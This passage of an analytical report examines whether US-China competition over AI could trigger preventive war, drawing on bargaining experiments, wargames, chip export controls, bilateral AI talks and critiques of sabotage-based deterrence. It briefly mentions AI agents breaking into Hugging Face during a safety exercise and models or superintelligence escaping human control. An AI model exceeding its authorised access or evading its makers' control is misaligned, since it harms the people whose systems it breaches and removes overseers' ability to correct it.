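|---|---|---|---|
| Tingley, long future | 70, then 30 percent | Always | 63 percent |
| Tingley, short future | 70, then 30 percent | Never | 51 percent |
| Abbink and colleagues, larger shift | 80, then 30 percent | Always | 56.6 percent |
| Abbink and colleagues, smaller shift | 70, then 30 percent | Never | 41 percent |
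| Abbink and colleagues, larger shift with binding promises | 80, then 30 percent | Never | 44.3 percent |

If players had followed the theory exactly, the rate of fighting would have been 100 percentage points higher in the conditions that should produce war than in those that should produce peace. The actual differences were between 12 and 16 points. The model correctly predicts what makes fighting more likely, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular pair will fight.

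Caution is probably part of the reason. In the main version of Abbink and colleagues' game, a declining player who receives the maximum offer can keep 10 tokens for certain or take a gamble with an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, but many sensible people would take the 10. Abbink and colleagues also suggest that 10 out of 20 tokens looked fair. Leaders considering war face a much bigger gamble, so caution might restrain them more than the simple model implies.

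However, declining players still fought in 31.8 percent of games in which the rising player made a binding promise of at least 11 tokens, even though peace was then the better deal. A government that could make its promises believable would therefore reduce the danger of war but not remove it.

### Promises, talk and the cost of fighting

Rising players in Abbink and colleagues' main version behaved much as the theory of commitment problems predicts. Once they were stronger, they gave their partners an average of less than half a token out of 10. They had announced nonbinding plans for the second stage beforehand, but declining players ignored these plans. Other countries might also ignore a leading AI power's announcements about how generously it would share its future wealth.

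Conversation worked better than announcements. Abbink and colleagues let some pairs freely exchange non-binding messages for two minutes before each game, and these pairs fought less. Pairs that played together repeatedly in fixed roles also fought less. Tingley found more fighting when the future was longer, but in that game a longer future means the declining player is weak for longer. In the repeated version of Abbink and colleagues' game, the balance of power resets before each new game, so a rising player who behaves well can earn trust and benefit from it next time. Tingley's game seems closer to the case that matters here, because a country that has lost its industrial lead to a rival's AI does not automatically get it back.

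The cost of fighting had a large effect. Raising it from 5 tokens per player to 9 almost eliminated preventive wars, provided the rising player offered the maximum in the first stage. Lowering it to 1 token led to more fighting. Abbink and colleagues see hope in this for countries with weapons as destructive as nuclear ones. The result fits Fearon's view that nuclear weapons make preventive war between great powers unattractive, and a nuclear war would be far worse for the winner than paying 9 tokens to win 20. But the low-cost result applies to the danger described earlier, in which leaders expect a short war over limited aims, fought partly by machines.

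Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared Fearon's two main explanations for war in the laboratory. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was due to shift. This doesn't prove that private information had no effect, but it is some evidence against the idea that openness about AI programs would be enough to keep the peace. Quek also studied Japan's decisions before Pearl Harbor to check whether the mechanism he found among paid volunteers appears in real governments, and he reports that the historical and experimental results agree.

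Fighting was much rarer after the shift than before it. In Abbink and colleagues' main version, only 11 percent of the games that reached the second stage ended in a fight, and in almost all of those the rising player had offered fewer than 10 tokens in total. This matches the theoretical claim that a lead is most dangerous while it is emerging. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the players most inclined to fight had often done so already, and those who remained would have forfeited their first-stage share by fighting.

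None of these results depends on superintelligence, since Tingley and Abbink and colleagues mention no technology to their players. The size of the shift is a bigger problem, because the declining players lost 40 or 50 percentage points in a single step. By the earlier estimate, even a rival growing at 30 percent a year would shift the balance by only about 5 points a year. The games are therefore more like a sudden military breakthrough, or a rivalry with several years between chances to bargain, than like steady growth.

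Neither game spreads the shift over many small steps, so neither tests the model's most important prediction for AI-driven growth, that gradual change is safer. An experimenter could easily test this by letting the odds fall from 70 to 30 percent in eight steps of 5 points instead of one step of 40. Governments competing over AI also have more options and much less information than the players, who knew the odds exactly, could not build weapons in secret and could slow the other side down only by going to war.

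### Surveys and language models

Paid games reveal little about how people would respond to AI itself, because the experimenters deliberately leave out the subject of the dispute. In a survey experiment, which includes it, researchers describe a crisis to a large sample of people, randomly vary one detail, and compare how many people support an attack in each version. To test the strategy's distinction between forbidden and permitted competition, researchers could tell half the respondents that a rival was close to building a superintelligence, and the other half that it was automating its factories and would soon have three times their country's output. If both groups were about equally willing to bomb the rival's data centers, the distinction would mean little to the public.

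Such a survey would measure opinions about an imaginary crisis, and people might answer differently if their own relatives were likely to fight. It would also measure the public's opinions, although a small group of leaders usually decides whether to begin a war. Public support affects that decision by making war politically easier or harder for them. A treatment that raised support from 20 to 30 percent would have a large effect by the standards of survey research, but a leader might still have no reason to attack.

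Researchers can also have language models play the governments in a simulated crisis. Each run costs little, so they can repeat the same crisis a thousand times and change only how fast one side falls behind. But all these runs sample one model rather than a range of governments. They can give a very precise estimate of what that model does, which may have little to do with what a cabinet would do.

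There are several reasons to expect language models to act differently from governments in a crisis. A model learns from histories, news and fiction, which give far more attention to crises that end in war than to those that end peacefully. Its developer's later training may make it less likely to recommend force, or more likely to go along with a user's war game. Small changes to the instructions can change its choices. It also has no cities, voters or office to lose, and the fear of losing them does much to deter governments. A model's behavior in these simulations would be more directly relevant if a government relied on that model for advice in a crisis, but it would still be evidence about the adviser, whose advice the government could ignore.

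### Wargames about AI rivalry

In a wargame, people act for governments and respond to events. Different groups reach different decisions through discussion, and designers can rarely run enough sessions to isolate a cause. But players with relevant experience may think of moves that a theorist left out.

RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Rich Girven, a member of the team, reports 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per two-hour session. The participants included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. They play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and recommend a response to a crisis over advanced AI.

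*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercises built around a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players debated the risk that China would reach AGI first. A companion report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four sessions of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. Both scenarios concern AGI, which need not be superintelligent, so the exercises are relevant in principle to AI short of superintelligence.

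But the format can't show whether an AI lead causes war. The designers write the crisis in advance, so its occurrence is not a finding. The players also represent only one government. They can recommend a strike, a concession or a faster AI program, but no opposing team decides whether to accept the concession or attack first. The exercises are better evidence of what American advisers might propose when surprised than of how two rivals would behave over years of unequal growth.

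Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about the development of advanced AI, played by opposing teams. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The game had reached 2026, and every team was racing to build AGI. Within about an hour of play, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and the simulated world was soon close to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

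So the danger of war arose while every team was still trying to build AI as capable as people, long before any of them had a superintelligence. The immediate cause was an attempt to hold a rival back, as in 1941, when the United States stopped selling oil to Japan. This route to war is plausible, and Copeland's theory of trade expectations would predict it. But the moderator decided how much the export ban raised the odds of an invasion. The session shows that a group of informed people quickly chose a total ban and that the moderator considered it dangerous, but it doesn't show how China would react.

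Facilitators who have run Intelligence Rising many times report that, across sessions, players try to accumulate AI researchers, computing power and data. They also report that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the simulated world less stable. Running the games has made the facilitators considerably more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict. Their experience deserves some weight because they have seen many different groups make these decisions. But they also chose the rules, and players are more likely to race in a game about a race to AGI.

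The American team's export ban also makes it hard to apply the Paris session to ordinary economic competition. Players who expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming advantage have a strong reason to cut off a rival's chips at once. If the same players had expected only that China's economy would grow a few percentage points faster than America's, they might have kept selling. Designers could separate the two motives by running the game with some groups that believe AI will stop at roughly human ability and others that expect superintelligence to follow. They could then compare how often the rivalry turns violent in each kind of group.

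## How states have responded to AI competition so far

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These restrictions are less complete than those the American team imposed in the Paris wargame. China has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need. The two countries have not gone to war over AI, and there is no public evidence that either has sabotaged the other's data centers or chip factories. How reassuring this is depends on how far AI has shifted power between them.

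### How far ahead the United States is

America has a large lead in money and chips, but not in everything else that AI requires. The chip figures below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* and *Hyperscalers control most compute*, both by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The other figures come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

| Measure | United States | China |
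|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Share of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips, end of 2025 | 71 percent (five largest companies only) | Just over 5 percent (all companies) |
| Share of the world's top AI researchers working for its organizations | 32 percent | 37 percent |
| Electricity generation (United States = 1) | 1 | 2 |

The twelve-to-one ratio of American to Chinese private investment in AI exaggerates the gap in total spending because China's government pays for much of the country's AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, cites an estimate that Chinese public spending on AI would reach $56 billion in 2025. Adding China's private investment from 2024 gives about $65 billion, or 60 percent of the American private total. This comparison is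 rough because the years differ and the American figure leaves out public spending.

The difference in chips is probably more important. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about fourteen times as much AI computing power as all Chinese companies combined. The five companies' share has risen from 63 percent in early 2024, while China's has fallen. But the estimate leaves out smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, so they can use more than it counts. A country's computing power can also grow while its share falls. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so a country whose share fell from 8 to 5 percent that year would still have nearly doubled its computing power.

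The leading Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than these figures suggest. The Council of Economic Advisers quotes a November 2025 Microsoft report, which found that only seven countries, including China, had models among the world's top 200. Israel came last of the seven, 11 months behind the United States, so China's best model was at most 11 months behind. At today's growth rates, an economy that adopted every technology 11 months late would be only about 3 percent smaller than its rival's.

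Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have less reason to start a preventive war.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on what counts as use. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that 78 percent of organizations used AI in some way in 2024. But only about 10 percent of American firms used it to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4 percent two years earlier. The Council gives no comparable figure for Chinese firms. Building the best models also doesn't guarantee that people will use them. The United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft estimates cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

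Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that accidents and disruption will reduce the gains from AI, so a country that adopts it later but manages the risks better could overtake the early leader. This is plausible if accidents are common and damaging, but Jackson supports the argument with hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements.

### What AI has added to output

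The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that investment in AI raised American GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This estimate counts spending on things like data centers but excludes any productivity gains from using them. If AI gave one of two equal economies an extra 1.3 percent of output in a year and the other nothing, the first economy's share of their combined output would rise from 50 to 50.3 percent. China's rise between 1990 and 2021 shifted the balance of output nearly four times as fast.

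Nobody has yet found a clear effect of AI on productivity across the whole American economy. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that productivity had started to grow faster four or five years earlier, too early for generative AI to be the cause, and that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear. The productivity J-curve described earlier would predict this delay, so the delay doesn't show that the eventual effect will be small.

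The Council also collects forecasts of how much AI will raise output. Acemoglu expects at most 1.6 percent over ten years, and Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent. Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, give a range that reaches 45 percent. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that output would grow by 45 percent every year if AI could do every human task.

The table applies these forecasts to one of two equal economies and assumes that the other gains nothing from AI. In the last row, the other economy grows at 3 percent.

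| Effect of AI on the first economy | Its share of combined output | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 percent more output after ten years | 50.4 percent after ten years | 0.04 points |
| 7 percent more output after ten years | 51.7 percent after ten years | 0.2 points |
| 45 percent more output after ten years | 59.2 percent after ten years | 0.9 points |
| 45 percent growth every year | 58.5 percent after one year | 8.5 points |

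Even 45 percent more output after a decade would shift the balance of power more slowly than China's rise did, and that rise did not cause a war. In the earlier example, a rising state could offset a shift of up to about eight points a year with concessions. Only Hanson's forecast exceeds that rate. The forecasts in the first three rows assume that AI replaces only part of human labor. The disagreement that matters most for the balance of power is therefore whether AI will eventually do nearly all work, and data from the past few years can't settle it.

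### What the two governments want

The Council's paper is named after the Great Divergence, historians' term for the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council asks whether AI could cause a second one, and describes the Trump administration as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance". The administration's methods include building data centers faster, reducing regulation and exporting American technology. The Council doesn't define how large a lead would count as dominance or discuss how a rival might react to one.

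The Council also largely leaves AGI out of its analysis and concentrates on what it calls narrow or specialized AI, so the White House's official case for dominance doesn't depend on superintelligence. The White House's economic program resembles the competition that *Superintelligence Strategy* encourages, but its stated goal seems closer to the "bids for economic and military dominance" that the paper lists as a threat.

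The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general. In November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in the Epoch Times article *Bessent*. He was not necessarily talking about AI vastly better than humans, but his remark still expresses the winner-takes-all belief that Frelinger and Mueller consider dangerous.

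China's declared aims are also mostly economic and military. In 2017 its government set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The latest five-year plan increases investment in AI to make the country more self-reliant, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China's leaders also want higher productivity to make up for a shrinking workforce, which would be a strong reason to automate even without a rival.

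The American and Chinese militaries also want more AI. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If both militaries use AI to make decisions faster, a flash war becomes more likely, whichever side has the better AI.

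Jackson separates the race to build AGI from the races to adopt AI in the economy, use it in the armed forces and dominate the world market for it. Most of the official aims described here belong to the last three. Leaders may also privately fear a rival's superintelligence, but they have not needed that fear to justify competing.

### Chip controls and China's response

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department introduced its controls on AI chips the following month, saying that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the broader purpose as keeping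 Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI, whether for military or civilian use.

The controls have grown stricter over time, but with several reversals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also lets sellers with a license supply the H200 to Chinese companies. The H200 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, but not its most advanced.

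In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule and restricted remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. The Bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover such rentals, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran.

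The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). China's 5 percent share would be about 750,000, so the limit is about a thousandth of what Chinese companies already own. The rule exempts the systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media, which suggests that the American government wants to slow China's frontier AI more than its ordinary online business.

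In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is needed to protect national security and stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls. The announcement doesn't mention AI escaping human control or a rival gaining a decisive advantage. The rule also abolished controls on model weights, which a government mainly afraid of a rival's superintelligence would have had reason to keep. But this is weak evidence about motives, because the chips that run an automated factory or a targeting system can also help train a superintelligence, so any of these fears could lead a government to restrict them.

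China has responded by restricting exports of minerals whose supply it controls. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, one day after Washington expanded its chip controls. Chinese officials cited national security, but the timing looks like retaliation. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce.

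These minerals give China bargaining power. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a forecast that by 2030 data centers alone could need more than a tenth of the gallium the world now produces. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that American officials were still trying to resolve shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals when Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026. In Powell's version of the bargaining model, American dependence on Chinese minerals makes war less likely. But each government also has a reason to end its dependence, and this restraint on war would disappear if both succeeded.

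China is trying to replace American chips with its own. Almost all the Chinese models in the Council's data were trained on American hardware. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are building their own supply. Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind. He has an interest in making the export controls look effective, but the weak orders suggest that China will accept slower progress for a while in return for independence.

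China's position is less urgent than Japan's was in 1941, partly because its existing chips keep working and its factories can make less advanced ones. A growing gap in computing power might hurt China a great deal, but it wouldn't leave the country's forces unable to fight by a particular date. Self-sufficiency in chips should reduce the pressure further, but it would also mean that China had less to lose if a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories.

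There is little evidence so far that the AI rivalry has increased China's pressure on Taiwan. China held large military exercises around the island in August 2022, two months before the first American controls on AI chips. It called them a response to a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and it blamed later exercises on Taiwanese politics and contacts with the United States. China claimed Taiwan long before modern AI existed, so chips could at most affect when it acts. The actual controls have been more gradual than the export ban in the Paris wargame, so the absence of an invasion doesn't show that the wargame's moderator was wrong about the danger.

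### Talks about accidents and human control

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said the talks would cover risks and benefits.

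The channel is mainly a response to accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. In a case confined to one country, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the American government had ordered an attack. A quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation.

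As of November 17, two months later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. A government might also hesitate to admit that its most advanced system had failed, because the report could reveal what that system can do.

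Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

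The understanding that Bessent described would reduce the danger of a flash war if both armed forces kept to it. But nobody has defined what counts as a major military action, and neither country could easily check how much of a decision the other's officers had made themselves. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

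None of these agreements limits how far one country may get ahead. Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay in front. The new rule on remote access took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two governments seem able to cooperate against accidents that would hurt both while still trying to weaken each other. This fits Root's model, in which shared dangers make cooperation attractive. Cooperation of this kind doesn't address the commitment problem, because neither side has promised to limit its future strength or given the other a way to enforce such a promise.

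### How much the peace since 2022 can prove

We would expect four years of peace even if AI competition had made war considerably more likely. Doubling the annual risk of 1 in 200 used earlier would lower the chance of four peaceful years only from 98 to 96 percent. If the annual risk were 1 in 20, the chance would still be 81 percent.

The bargaining model also predicts peace in these conditions, because AI's measured effect on the balance of output is a fraction of a percentage point a year. The record since 2022 therefore fits both the view that economic competition in AI is safe and the view that it becomes dangerous once growth is fast enough. It is evidence against the more extreme claim that great powers will attack as soon as a rival takes a clear lead in AI. The United States has had a large lead in chips for years, and China has responded with export controls, investment and talks.

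Governments began restricting each other's supplies before AI had changed the balance of power. The United States issued its first chip controls several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and well before anyone could measure generative AI's effect on output. Both governments are acting on what they expect AI to do. If growth accelerated enough for leaders to expect a shift of several points a year, they might take harsher measures before most of that shift had happened.

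## What security analysts conclude about the strategy

Governments already compete over AI because of what they expect it to do. Security analysts have tried to work out which of these expectations would lead a government to attack a rival, and they disagree about how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Most of these analysts write about AGI or superintelligence, and only some of their arguments apply to less capable AI.

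### When leaders would choose to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, which includes AI well short of superintelligence. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in the paper's framework: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive strategies would work, the downsides of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

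The expected shift depends most directly on the technology. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Clark adds that a country may feel it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly. Armed forces may well adopt it slowly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who thinks AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on how well the military absorbs it.

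Whether an attack would work depends partly on how many places the attacker has to hit. Burdette and Demelash suggest that a country could protect its AGI program with dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. An automated economy would be an even harder target. Sabotage might ruin a training run in one building, but once a country had copied its trained models to thousands of factories, an attacker would have to destroy much of its industry.

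Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and if they thought force could prevent this without escalating to a general war. Bombing a large part of a nuclear power's industry would probably start such a war.

Whether leaders expect a stronger rival to attack or make excessive demands depends more on the two countries' history than on AI. Many German leaders expected war in 1914, and a Chinese or American leader might come to expect a war over Taiwan.

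Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. The abstract of a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive "attacks", which can include strikes short of war.

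This fits the bargaining model, in which a strong state facing decline has more reason to attack than a weak one. It also means the danger in the permitted competition may come from a leader whose rival is catching up. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking, and a monopoly on human-level AI might last only months if the leading countries stay as close as they are now.

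The table shows how much each expectation that worries Burdette and Demelash depends on superintelligence, judging by evidence from growth models and military analysis.

| What leaders might expect | If AI only matches people | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Possible once machines do nearly all work, including physical work | Possible, and probably sooner |
| Decisive military advantage | Possible in a limited war, but unlikely against a large and secure nuclear arsenal | Might extend to nuclear forces, though Fearon doubts it |
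| Rapid change | Years, since countries must build robots, factories and weapons | Perhaps months for the AI itself, and longer for factories |
| A lasting lead | Doubtful unless the leader stops its technology from spreading | More plausible, because rivals might copy too slowly |

None of the four strictly requires superintelligence, but they are less likely to occur together without it. Leaders could still mistakenly expect all four. They might also attack a rival that had human-level AI because they expected superintelligence to follow, so the economic competition would be dangerous partly because of a system that nobody had built. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could either make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they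 can't measure.

### Whether a large ordinary lead is bearable

Hendrycks and Khoja give the best defense of the strategy's dividing line, contrasting sole access to superintelligence with ordinary military asymmetries that are "costly but bearable". In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. China was only about six months behind the United States when Wildeford and Delaney wrote. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one, which is why they draw the line at recursion. If research ran ten times as fast as before, a country six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of progress.

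According to this reply, the real danger comes from the size of the gap. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who apparently worked on the strategy, writes that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, and that recursion matters because it could widen that gap suddenly. Delaney also thinks there is no particular threshold at which superintelligence gives one country supremacy. But if the gap is what matters, one created by robot factories and better weapons could matter too. Recursion would then be a convenient warning sign of dominance, but watching for it would miss some of the ways a country could achieve dominance.

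States have tolerated a rival's large lead before. The Soviet Union lived under an American nuclear monopoly while it built its own bomb, Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere, and China has tolerated a large American lead in chips. In each case the weaker side expected to catch up or gave up something far from home. A growing lead in industry would remove the hope of catching up. It could also affect places the weaker side cares about deeply, such as Taiwan for China.

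The comparison with traditional military asymmetries may also be too narrow. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, was made for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies threaten countries they previously couldn't. A rival can counter a better tank with a better anti-tank missile, but it has no comparable way to counter an economy that can produce more of everything.

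However, a very bad outcome is still bearable if war would be worse. A country with secure nuclear weapons can survive a long period of economic and conventional inferiority, but it would probably not survive a nuclear war fought to prevent one. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view of ordinary asymmetries. But the same reasoning would apply to superintelligence if nuclear deterrence survived it, as Fearon expects. So Hendrycks and Khoja's distinction between ordinary asymmetries and superintelligence depends on the claims that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence or escape its makers' control.

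Delaney distinguishes between a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to win, and an overwhelming one, which also lets it win while losing almost nothing. A leading country with only a decisive advantage might leave its rival alone, because a confrontation would take resources from its own growth and end profitable trade. An industrial lead over a nuclear power would be decisive at most. The leader's self-interest would therefore give the rival some protection, but the rival might not want to depend on that for decades.

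### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Analysts at RAND have criticized MAIM mostly for how it would affect the race for superintelligence. Their arguments are also relevant to whether anyone could use it to police economic and military competition.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the objections he raised earlier with Rehman and Mueller. A country would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets, which he thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. It would also need reliable intelligence about its rival's progress, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Each government would watch the other's AI with something close to paranoia, and a mistake could start a war.

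The objection that an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of sites to delay a project is weak, because Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to begin with covert interference and become more severe only if the rival persists. They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. This is fair, but a doctrine under which governments prepare sabotage could still make misjudgments more likely to end in an attack.

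Another objection in the RAND commentary is that sabotage threatens a country with the same loss it would suffer by complying, namely the end of its program. Suppose that a program is worth V to a country, that sabotage would destroy it with probability q, and that the country could keep a share s of its value by avoiding whatever its rival forbids. Continuing is worth (1 − q)V on average and holding back is worth sV, so the threat works only if

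s > 1 − q.

If a country would give up everything by holding back, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if destruction is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can still push a country toward less risky methods. If a country could keep 80 percent of the value by leaving people in charge of AI research, sabotage would need only a 20 percent chance of success to deter it from handing that research over to AI.

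The same formula helps explain why the strategy does not target economic competition. A country that gave up automating its economy might keep only 20 percent of AI's value, so sabotage would need an 80 percent chance of success to deter it from automating. A saboteur could strengthen the threat by planning to do more damage than the program was worth, but that would also give the victim more reason to retaliate.

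Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can move toward superintelligence in steps so small that none of them justifies an attack. They also note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by pointing to similar threats. American generals have said they would answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where the limit is. But shutting down a country's power grid is a single hostile act, while a country builds robot factories gradually, and its fiftieth differs little from its forty-ninth.

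In a later review, Delaney estimates how likely each step of the argument is. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China would cause such a delay and the United States would refuse to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's guesses, and the second estimate depends partly on the third, since China would be less willing to act if it expected fierce retaliation.

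Delaney counts a country as nearly disempowered if its government falls or if it is no longer a great power. Superintelligence isn't the only thing that could cost a country its great-power status. A country that produced a tenth as much as its rival might no longer count as a great power even if nobody could invade it. But falling that far behind would take years, and its leaders would have many chances to respond before concluding that they had to attack.

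### Restraint, resilience and riding out the race

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Advances would come at different times in different fields, and many would take years to produce usable goods or weapons, so no country would suddenly gain complete control. He expects a series of more limited dangers, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a model that escapes control, which neither superpower could prevent by attacking the other's data centers.

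But gradual progress doesn't guarantee a slow shift in power. An economy growing at 30 percent a year changes only a little each day but would soon leave a slower rival far behind. Mazarr's argument is more reassuring if AI also takes a long time to affect output, as it has so far.

Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He would also have the United States use its new capabilities with restraint, collect better intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society more resilient. So he wants economic and military competition to continue, much as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but without either side enforcing limits by sabotage.

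A promise not to attack is also credible only if the country making it will have reasons to keep it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as the leading country, could persuade others that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty large enough to deter America today may mean little to it later. If a country pledged to forfeit 5 percent of its current GDP for breaking its word, the same sum would be less than 0.4 percent of its GDP after ten years of 30 percent annual growth. A country's leaders and aims may also change, so a sincere promise by one government may not reassure anyone about the next.

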